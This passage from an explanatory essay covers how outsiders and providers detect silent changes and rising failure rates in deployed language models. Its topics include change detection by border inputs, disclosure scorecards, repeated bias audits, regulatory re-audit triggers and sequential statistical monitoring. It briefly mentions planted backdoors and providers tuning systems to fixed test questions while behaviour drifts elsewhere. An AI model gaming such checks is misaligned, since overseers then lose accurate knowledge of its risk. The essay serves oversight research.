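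Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 23% of reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the output text. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, and for most inputs a small change to the model doesn't alter that choice. For a few inputs, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and server noise determine which one is chosen, and the reply switches back and forth. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie. The paper proves that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes easier and easier to detect on a border input, while it becomes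 undetectable on an ordinary one.

To find border inputs, the researchers send many short random inputs three times each and keep those that get different replies. They sample five of these 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. If two replies to an input are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, so relying on a single border input would cause frequent false alarms. If the results for the five inputs are independent, all five would show matching replies in only about one check in a thousand.

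Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a separate search, the researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints, but they had excluded endpoints priced above $0.50 per million tokens, so this result is weak evidence about the most expensive models.

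Neither method measures risk. An alarm means that the distribution of the first token after a meaningless prompt has changed. New chips, a compressed copy of the weights, a safety patch or a planted backdoor could each cause that. S is an absolute distance, so it is positive whether the model has become safer or more dangerous. A large S also doesn't necessarily mean that the failure rate has changed much.

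The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a system is safe either. A faulty filter that acts only on medical questions would not change the reply to "x". The routing fault at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so a day of hourly checks would have included about 0.2 misrouted requests, too few to noticeably change an average. Log-probability tracking compares one day with the next, so it can miss a slow trend. A request from a bare API account doesn't include any user's memory, so it can miss faults that depend on that memory. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their method as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. It doesn't make that investigation cheaper, because experts still have to label conversations.

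### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need these tests less if providers announced what they changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Its Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well an outsider could follow such changes from what companies publish. The scorecard's 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether safety evaluations refer to the version on sale. Abraham and Bucknall applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, and used four further questions for seven companies that host other people's models.

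One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a verbatim passage for every score. A co-author then audited the evidence. Where a question scored zero for every company, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

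| What the company publishes or offers | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match a served model to its evaluation | 0 |

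Most of these companies evidently test their models and publish a good deal about it, but the published results are hard to match to the products. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to linking the two because it names the snapshot it tested, although some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions. Outsiders still have to trust that the weights, prompt and filters behind that name are the ones Anthropic evaluated.

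A test result reported under a general model name can become outdated without the name changing. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the seven companies with a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used, so an evaluation of the API model may not describe the model most people use.

Better practice is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if they do. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the deployment is identical. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read to forbid it. An outsider who distrusts the documents and repeats the tests may therefore be in breach of contract.

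The scorecard measures disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have a stable model, but outsiders cannot confirm that from what the company publishes.

### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini's study directly tested whether an old result still holds. In September 2025, four language models, from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, acted as a venture capital fund. Each read a start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles, and each model saw every profile 25 times. Facchini repeated the exercise in September 2026 and again five weeks later, with newer models and, in the last round, five more pitches. The three rounds totalled 248,400 calls.

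After a year, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name through the same service. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired its model, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. OpenAI still served its dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, but in October 2026 it announced that it would shut down that snapshot in January 2027.

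The models gave more money to founders from elite universities in all 16 runs, and this bias persisted across five providers and 13 months. In the final round, which tested six models on six pitches, the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini uses this premium because it is large and common to all the models, and does not claim that it is unfair, since a fund might have reasons to value an elite degree.

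The average advantage that GPT-4.1 gave elite founders shrank from €16,950 in 2025 to €12,966 in 2026, then moved by less than €700 over the following five weeks. Its advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared within the year. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini tracked changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the units of analysis and corrects for multiple comparisons. There is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but only weak evidence about which effects changed.

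DeepSeek's newer model showed more bias in which founders got funding, but less in how much they got. The gap in how often elite and other founders got funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among those who got funding, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who had chosen the amount per funded founder as the official measure would have reported a large improvement.

Some results changed even faster. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a premium of 0.71 standard deviations in September and 0.88 in October, under the same name and settings. Facchini ran each model only once per round on this pitch, so the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. The replies in the 2025 data did not record which model had answered, so the identification of GPT-4.1 rests on the saved program code. Facchini developed the main hypotheses after seeing the data from September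 2025 and September 2026. For three of the four providers, the comparison between old and new models also reflects a year's gap between tests.

The GPT-4.1 result doesn't necessarily contradict the log-probability tracking that found no changes at OpenAI, because the tracking ran from June to December 2025 and Facchini's year ran until September 2026.

Because the premium remained after every change of model, Facchini suggests auditing a whole class of models instead of one. This would help a regulator who wants to know whether language models tend to favour elite founders, but it is much less useful for calculating R_t. The provider of the invented assistant already knows that language models sometimes give dangerous medical advice, and needs to know whether its own assistant does so once in 10,000 conversations or once in 1,000.

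Providers' promises of notice do not ensure that a tested model stays the same. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies and found stated notice periods of up to six months for retiring a model, but no contract that guaranteed a stable one. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their policies stated six. When Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026, it disclosed the change in a changelog, but nothing in the model's replies indicated it.

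### Rules for measuring again

New York City goes by the calendar. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and a result counts for up to a year. How much of that year the audit describes the tool in use depends on how often the tool changes. If changes arrive at random at a rate of λ a year and audits take place every T years, the expected share of the interval before the first change is

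(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 changes a year. At that rate, an annual audit would apply to the current version 67% of the time and a quarterly audit 90%. The invented assistant changes every two weeks, so an annual audit would be up to date for two weeks in 52, or 4% of the time. Many changes won't affect the result, but nobody knows which ones until somebody tests the new version.

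A calendar rule is easy to check, but New York has struggled even with that. In December 2025 the State Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective" because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 lawyers expected the agency to become more aggressive across all its work, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

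Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must pass an assessment before sale, and a "substantial modification" afterwards brings new obligations, including reassessment. Broadly, a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys such a ranking tool. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is much less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer retrains the tool on last year's applications, lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or receives an upgrade with a different underlying language model, though each could change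 who gets an interview.

A vendor can reduce the need for later assessments by making the first one broad, because changes that the first assessment anticipated are generally not substantial, and the Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. CERRE also describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and others use the scores to advise on anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. An update to the scoring system that stays within its declared plan is unlikely to be substantial. Yet the other systems, which nobody has modified, may now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them.

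These rules do not yet apply. A deal reached in May 2026 moved the date for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on what makes a modification substantial.

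Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow the EU's code of practice, which includes lighter evaluations at trigger points such as elapsed time or computing power. Abraham and Bucknall criticise European rules for using words like "material" and "substantial" without saying how much behaviour has to change. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models do define a substantial modification numerically, but the threshold is an amount of computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning.

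Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own consequence. A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation if a benchmark score moved past a set threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety questions changed significantly, or a new dangerous capability appeared. A drift trigger would require updated documentation if answers to a large fixed set of prompts shifted by more than a calibrated amount. A component trigger would require the provider to log and disclose any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools or routing. The thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that providers could tune their systems to the fixed questions while behaviour drifted elsewhere. Rotating the questions or keeping some of them secret would help.

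The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get changes approved in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device's AI, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). Some changes still need a new application, and FDA guidance covers when (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*,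 dates from August 2025.

### One prompt change and a slow build-up of memory

Most of these rules would not legally cover a general chat assistant, but applying them to one shows what each would detect. Suppose the provider of the hypothetical assistant adds a line to the system prompt that limits health answers to 100 words, and the assistant starts leaving out warnings about drug interactions. Suppose, separately, that stored memories raise the failure rate for long-standing users by 2% a week, compounding weekly.

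| Rule | New line in the prompt | Slow build-up of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Missed until the next audit | Detectable if auditors test accounts with full memories |
| Capability trigger | Fires only if scores or refusals move enough | Same, and only with full memories |
| Drift trigger | Probably fires, since answers get shorter | Fires if the comparison is with a fixed baseline |
| Component trigger | Fires at once | Probably never fires |
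| EU "substantial modification" | Depends on the first assessment | Probably not, if the first assessment foresaw memory |
| EU code of practice | Fires only if a time-based evaluation is due | Fires on schedule, if the schedule goes by time |
| FDA-style plan | Provider must run the agreed test first | Covered only if the plan sets tests for memory |

The new line would set off the component trigger soonest, because that trigger applies to any edit of the prompt, whatever the effect. But it only requires the provider to disclose the edit. The capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation, but the new line could easily fail to set it off, since leaving out a warning is not a refusal and need not lower a benchmark score. A trigger based on computing power would not apply, because rewriting a prompt involves no training.

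An FDA-style plan is the only one of these rules that would require a test before release. If the plan covered changes to the prompt's wording and specified a set of medical questions and a maximum failure rate, the provider would have to run those questions before releasing such a change. The test would catch only the failures that its questions reveal. Anthropic's tests of its own word limits, for example, missed the problem.

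Memory is harder because the stored notes grow while the software stays the same, so a rule triggered by edits doesn't fire. It is also unclear whether the notes count as the kind of continued learning that the AI Act's exception covers. A drift trigger can work, but the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the failure rate rises 2% a week and the trigger fires at a 10% rise. If it compares each week with the one before, it will never fire, even though after a year the failure rate is 1.02^52, or about 2.8, times what it was. With a fixed January baseline, it fires in the fifth week.

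All of this assumes that the tests use accounts with realistic memories. Scheduling tests by use also makes more sense than scheduling them by date, because a heavy user may build up as much memory in a week as others do in a year. Testers caught the simulated customer-service agent's sudden collapse because they checked it every ten rounds.

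## Detecting a rise in risk from a stream of outcomes

Experts at the provider of the invented assistant label 1,000 random conversations every day, so the provider can learn that something has gone wrong without waiting for an audit. Real labels are often late, missing or wrong, but detecting a rise in risk is a hard statistical problem even if every label is correct and arrives immediately, as we assume for now. The provider wants an alarm that goes off soon after the failure rate rises above a tolerated level, here 1 in 10,000, and seldom goes off otherwise.

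### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single look at the data. Suppose the provider runs one every day on that day's 1,000 labels and accepts a 1% chance of error. At the tolerated rate, two or more failures turn up on about 0.47% of days, so an alarm at two failures meets the 1% standard. But over a year of daily checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is

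1 − (1 − 0.0047)^365 ≈ 82%

The rule is also bad at detecting real changes. If the failure rate doubled, two or more failures would turn up on only one day in 57.

If each day's test uses all the labels since launch instead of only that day's, false alarms still accumulate, though more slowly because each test shares most of its data with the one before. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studied this problem in A/B tests, where companies watch results on a live dashboard and stop when a difference looks significant. If the data keep coming, a false alarm eventually becomes certain. In the paper's simulations, the false alarm rate had more than doubled by 10,000 observations, which for the assistant is ten days of labels. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a similar problem with leaderboards. With six equally good models and 200 looks at the data, standard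 methods with a nominal 5% error rate gave a wrong ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% with one planned look.

One fix is to divide the permitted error among the looks, for example half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tried this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* and found that the uncertainty around the estimate did not shrink as data accumulated, because each test had to meet a much stricter standard than the last. A more gradual division worked better but still wasted information because it did not account for the overlap between one look and the next.

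### Betting against the tolerated rate

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a method called testing by betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with M_0 = $1 and bets, before each label arrives, that the failure rate is above the tolerated rate ε. Let z be the observed loss, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Each label multiplies the gambler's money by a factor that depends on z and on the size of the bet, λ:

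M_t = M_(t−1) × [1 + λ(z_t − ε)]

The gambler may use earlier labels to choose λ, but not the label about to arrive, and must keep λ between 0 and 1/ε so that the money never becomes negative.

The expected value of the factor is 1 + λ(p − ε), where p is the true failure rate. If p is no higher than ε, this is at most 1, and the gambler cannot profit on average, whatever they bet and whenever they stop. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the failure rate is above ε. The provider chooses an acceptable false alarm rate δ, and the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/δ, which is $100 for δ = 0.01.

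This works however often the provider checks M. Let q be the probability that M ever reaches $100 when the failure rate is acceptable. A gambler who stops on reaching $100 would end up with at least 100 × q dollars on average. That average can't exceed the $1 at the start, so q is at most 1 in 100. The general result is called Ville's inequality. Because q covers the monitor's whole life, checking M every minute doesn't weaken this bound. The labels don't have to be independent, as long as the expected loss at each step, given everything that came before, is at most ε.

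### How long the provider would wait

If the gambler knew the new failure rate r in advance, the best bet would multiply the money by r/ε after each failure and by (1 − r)/(1 − ε) after each harmless conversation. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, every failure doubles the money and every harmless conversation costs 0.01% of it. The logarithm of M then grows per label by an average of

kl(r, ε) = r ln(r/ε) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − ε)] ≈ 0.0000386

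This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. The alarm goes off when ln M reaches ln(100), or about 4.6, which takes about

ln(100) / 0.0000386 ≈ 119,000 labels

At 1,000 labels a day, that takes four months, and the provider will have replaced the assistant eight times by then. If the doubled rate persists throughout, the assistant will also have failed 119,000 more times than at the old rate. A better statistical test would not help much. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that any monitor with the same control over false alarms needs at least this many observations, apart from corrections that become relatively small as the control gets stricter.

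Larger rises are much easier to detect:

| New failure rate | Labels needed | Days at 1,000 a day | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 426,000 | 426 | 213,000 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 119,000 | 119 | 119,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 11,400 | 11 | 46,000 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 3,300 | 3 | 30,000 |

The provider could typically detect a fivefold rise within the two-week life of a version, but not a doubling. A doubling is hard to detect mostly because the failures are so rare. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 2%, about 1,200 labels would be enough to detect it. Accepting a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 1% would halve the time needed to detect a doubling in the assistant's failure rate, to 60 days.

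All these figures are optimistic, because nobody knows the new rate in advance. If the rate has only doubled, a gambler whose bet is ideal for a fivefold rise will typically lose money in the long run, and the alarm will probably never go off. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the bet to the data seen so far:

λ = (μ − ε) / [σ² + (μ − ε)²]

Here μ and σ² are the average and variance of past losses, and λ is zero whenever μ is below ε. Even if these estimates already equaled their true values after the doubling, the formula would give a bet half the ideal size, and the wait would be about 148,000 labels. Cao instead divides the starting money among many fixed bets. With ten bets, one of them ideal, the wait is at most about 60,000 labels longer than if all the money were on the ideal bet, because that bet starts with only 10 cents.

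### Detection delays in experiments

Timans and colleagues tested the betting monitor on three problems, with a tolerated risk of 10% and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. In the first, an image classifier had to flag pictures unlike its training data as such pictures became more common. In the second, a classifier labelled satellite images of places where land use had changed since its training. In the third, a model predicted the condition of a naval gas turbine as it wore out. For each problem, they monitored about 100 versions of the system, each with a different decision cut-off, and repeated this 50 times.

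The betting method was compared with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the average observed loss exceeds 10%. Each delay below is the average number of observations between the actual rise in risk and the alarm, with one label per step.

| Problem and data used | Delay, simple average | Cut-offs with too many false alarms, simple average | Delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pictures, all data | 408 | 4% | 563 |
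| Unfamiliar pictures, last 50 steps | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images, all data | 166 | 2% | 262 |
| Satellite images, last 365 steps | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| Gas turbine, all data | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Gas turbine, last 50 steps | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in these tests. Its limit was a false alarm in up to 10% of runs, so it was probably more conservative than necessary, which partly explains the longer delays. The delays also varied a lot, and for the satellite images their standard deviation was larger than their average.

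Collecting more labels per step made detection faster but took more labels overall. With 50 labels per step, the delay for unfamiliar pictures fell from 563 steps to 414, which took about 20,700 labels. The assistant's provider can't use these delays to predict its own, because the tolerated risk in the experiments was a thousand times higher than the assistant's. The experiments do show that the false alarm guarantee holds under several kinds of gradual change.

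### Confidence sequences and the running average

An alarm gives only a yes or no, and the provider would also like to know how high the failure rate could be. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate with 95% probability when it is computed at one planned moment. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as labels arrive, and there is a 95% probability that every interval in the series contains the true rate. One way to build it is to imagine a separate gambler betting against each possible rate. The current interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have not yet made enough money to sound the alarm.

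Podkopaev and Ramdas use two bounds to monitor risk. They calculate an upper bound U on the system's risk before release, using a fixed set of labelled examples. After release they keep updating a lower bound L_t from a confidence sequence. The alarm goes off when

L_t > U + tolerance

If the error probabilities of the two bounds add up to δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The monitor tracks losses, so it can ignore harmless changes in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then distorted the images and set the monitor to detect a 10% rise in errors. Of these distortions, only shifting the digits within the frame consistently set off the alarm, though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm.

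The assistant's provider would have trouble getting U low enough. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the risk estimated from 1,000 labelled examples. That margin would be smaller for a rare failure, but even 1,000 conversations without a failure can't rule out a rate 30 times the tolerated one. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of U, which avoids this problem if the provider can say in advance what rate it will accept.

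When the risk varies over time, L_t is a bound on the *running risk*, the average expected loss since monitoring began. A late change can hide in that average. Suppose the assistant's failure rate doubles after 100 days and the provider sets the alarm at 1.5 times the old rate. After d more days, the average, as a multiple of the old rate, is

(100 × 1 + d × 2) / (100 + d)

This reaches 1.5 only when d = 100. Even with every conversation labelled perfectly and no sampling error, the provider would wait another 100 days, during which the assistant would produce 100,000 extra failures. In general, if the rate rises to k times its old level after T days and the alarm is set at a times that level, the delay is T(a − 1)/(k − a) days. With the same alarm, a doubling after a year at the old rate would take another year to detect.

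Timans and colleagues avoid this average by testing whether the expected loss has exceeded ε at any step. Their method can still be slow because the gambler may lose money during a long good period. With the ideal bet for a doubling, 100 days at the old rate would typically reduce $1 to about 5 cents. Detecting a doubling that began on day 100 would then take about 199 days instead of 119.

### Ways to shorten the wait

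The simplest response is to drop old data. Two weeks after the change, a moving 14-day window would contain only labels from after the change, but it would hold just 14,000 of them. On average, the experts would find 1.4 failures in that window at the old failure rate and 2.8 after a doubling. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% for a single look, the provider would have to set the alarm at six failures, and after a doubling the window would contain that many only 6.5% of the time. Windows therefore work best when labels are plentiful or the rise is large. Using only recent labels to choose λ preserves the guarantee, because any bet based on past data is allowed. But restarting M from $1 with each new window begins a new test, which has its own chance of a false alarm.

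Change-point methods restart more efficiently. The best known, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), can use the same bets but tops the gambler's money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that:

M_t = max(1, M_(t−1)) × [1 + λ(z_t − ε)]

A long good period no longer delays detection. But a gambler who keeps getting fresh money will eventually reach any target, so a false alarm is certain. The provider can control only the average number of observations before a false alarm, called the average run length. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the alarm threshold as a lower bound on this average, so a $100 threshold guarantees an average of only 100 labels, or about a tenth of a day.

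That guarantee is very loose for rare failures, and a direct calculation for the assistant gives a shorter delay. If the provider accepts a false alarm about once a year on average, CUSUM with the ideal bet detects a doubling after about a month and a half. This is much shorter than four months, but it still spans three versions of the assistant, and the provider no longer has the assurance that a false alarm will probably never happen. A stricter limit on false alarms would bring back much of the delay, because once they are rare, each doubling of the average time between them adds about 18 days. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) similarly notes that methods which control the probability of a false alarm, instead of the average run length, often take longer to detect changes.

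Targeted sampling can save far more labels. Suppose all the dangerous advice occurs in the 1% of conversations that concern medication. The failure rate among those conversations is then 1 in 100, so experts who read only those conversations could detect a doubling after about 1,200 labels, which would take a little over a day. This seems to me the obvious first step when we know where failures are likely to occur.

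Checks confined to one part of the traffic miss failures everywhere else. Cao proves that such checks can show the overall risk is too high only if the failures in that part exceed the limit by themselves.

Cao also studies a way to choose when to label. A monitor can watch the inputs without labeling them, then request many more labels when the inputs change. Cao tested this on US census data, using models trained on California data to predict people's incomes and travel times elsewhere. When a harmful change also altered the inputs, the best of three designs that relied on past labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect it as the input-based monitor. But when errors rose and the inputs stayed the same, the input-based monitor could miss the change. In the hardest test, it missed the change in all 500 runs, each lasting 200,000 rounds, while a hybrid that also sampled independently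 of the inputs missed it in 49.

The monitor also requested many labels when a change was harmless. In Washington, DC, the inputs differed from California's but the income model made fewer errors, and the monitor still requested more than 99% of the labels. The assistant's provider would face the same problem in exam season, when a surge in algebra homework could use up its experts' time.

The remaining option is to pool labels across versions, as the four-month calculation already does. The betting guarantee still holds, because it allows the system to change at every step. If no version exceeds the tolerated rate, the false alarm rate stays below δ. However, an alarm then shows only that some version was too risky, and that version may no longer be deployed. A single bad version can also go undetected. If one version has double the tolerated rate, its 14,000 labels typically multiply M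 by about 1.7, and the labels from a normal next version then reduce M by about a third.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports experiments that support both the benefit and the danger of pooling. In one test, a single running total of evidence, never reset over 100 periods with refreshed data, kept false alarms at 4.9%, below the limit of 10%. In another, a smaller language model replaced a larger one in a system designed to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. The new model missed it 16.4% of the time with settings based on the old model's scores, and 9.9% of the time after recalibration on fresh data. Pooling is therefore reasonable for testing whether a series of versions has stayed within a limit, but old labels are a poor basis for estimating the newest version's failure rate.

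### Watching many behaviours and groups

A provider will want to watch for more than one kind of failure. If it tracks 20 behaviours in each of 50 user groups, it needs 1,000 monitors. If each monitor has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the provider should expect about ten of them to raise one, and at least one false alarm is almost certain if the monitors are independent. Timans and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers each monitor over time, but not all the monitors together.

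The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of monitors. Johari and colleagues prove that it remains valid when people check the results continuously, provided that each test is valid under continuous checking. Each of the 1,000 monitors would need δ = 0.00001, which raises the alarm threshold from $100 to $100,000. Since the wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold, the number of labels needed to detect a doubling rises only by a factor of 2.5, from 119,000 to 298,000.

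A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Change-point methods such as CUSUM can't guarantee a low rate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any method with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. Even when nothing has changed, some monitor eventually raises an alarm, and making the monitors slower only delays it. If the provider stops to report when that alarm is raised, every change it reports is false.

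Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call error over patience. If the provider monitors for 14 days on average before reporting and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, it needs a limit of 0.1/14, or about 0.007 per day. With that limit, the first false alarm also takes at least 140 days on average when nothing changes. One of their procedures lowers the threshold for each monitor when several show evidence of a change, which would help detect a faulty release that affects many groups at once. The permitted error grows with time, though, so a provider that waits longer before reporting gets a weaker guarantee.

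No correction for multiple testing can make up for having too few labels in each group. An expert can check one conversation for all 20 behaviours, but each conversation belongs to only one group. If the 50 groups are equally large, each gets 20 labels a day. Collecting the 298,000 labels needed to detect a doubling in one group would then take about 41 years. Without any correction, it would still take 16 years.

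## Measuring when the true outcomes are unknown or late

These waiting times all assume that correct labels arrive on the day of the conversation. When labels are late, missing or wrong, providers can use automatic graders, rely on indirect signals such as a model's own uncertainty, or extrapolate from early reports. Each substitute has its own errors, which can change even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

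### Why labels are missing

Some harms take time to appear. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make, and in medicine it can last years. A monitor can still control false alarms when labels come late, and Podkopaev and Ramdas designed theirs to accept labels in delayed batches. But late labels delay detection. If the invented assistant's labels took 30 days to arrive, its provider would detect a fivefold rise in failures after 41 days instead of 11. If the rise persisted, another 120,000 extra failures would occur in those 30 days.

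Other harms happen outside the conversation, where the provider usually can't see them, and even the signs inside it may be faint. OpenAI describes risk that becomes clear only over time, from signals scattered across otherwise ordinary messages. A reviewer who sees one message at a time would probably miss it.

Many failures take an expert to recognise, and experts disagree. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the experts who rated OpenAI's models on sensitive mental health conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Disagreement matters most for rare failures. OpenAI warns that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can significantly change its reported numbers.

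Finally, the provider may not be allowed to read some conversations, and these may differ from the rest. Suppose users who refuse to let anyone read their conversations account for 20% of the assistant's conversations and half of its failures. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate among readable conversations is about 0.6 in 10,000. Labelling more of the readable conversations would make the provider's estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

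### What a grader's flags mean

A grader is a model or classifier that labels outputs automatically. Its sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose the provider has a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million conversations, 100 of them failures, it would flag about

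0.9 × 100 + 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,090

Only 90 of these flags, or 8%, are real. Anyone who took the flag rate for the failure rate would overestimate it elevenfold.

The standard correction dates from 1978 and bears the names of Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders. If f is the failure rate, then

flag rate = sensitivity × f + false positive rate × (1 − f)

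and solving for f gives

f = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the assistant this is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is 1 in 10,000, as it should be.

The correction works only if the provider knows the grader's two error rates. The table shows what happens if the provider keeps using 90% and 0.1% after something has changed.

| What changes | Flags per million | True failures per 10,000 | Corrected estimate per 10,000 |
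|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,090 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure rate doubles | 1,180 | 2 | 2 |
| False positive rate rises to 0.2% | 2,090 | 1 | 12 |
| False positive rate falls to 0.09% | 990 | 1 | Below zero |
| Sensitivity falls to 45% | 1,045 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the estimated failure rate becomes twelve times the true rate, although the assistant behaves exactly as before. Even a rise from 0.1% to 0.109% adds 90 flags per million, as many as a doubling of the failure rate would add.

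The grader's error rates are hard to measure precisely enough when failures are this rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to divide the calibration labels (the expert labels used to measure the grader's errors) so that the interval is as short as possible, but no division helps much here. To estimate the assistant's failure rate to within half its value, the provider would have to know the false positive rate to within about 0.0045 percentage points. That would take about 1.9 million expert labels on good conversations, or more than five years' work at 1,000 a day. Experts could reach the same precision with about 154,000 labels by reading random conversations without the grader.

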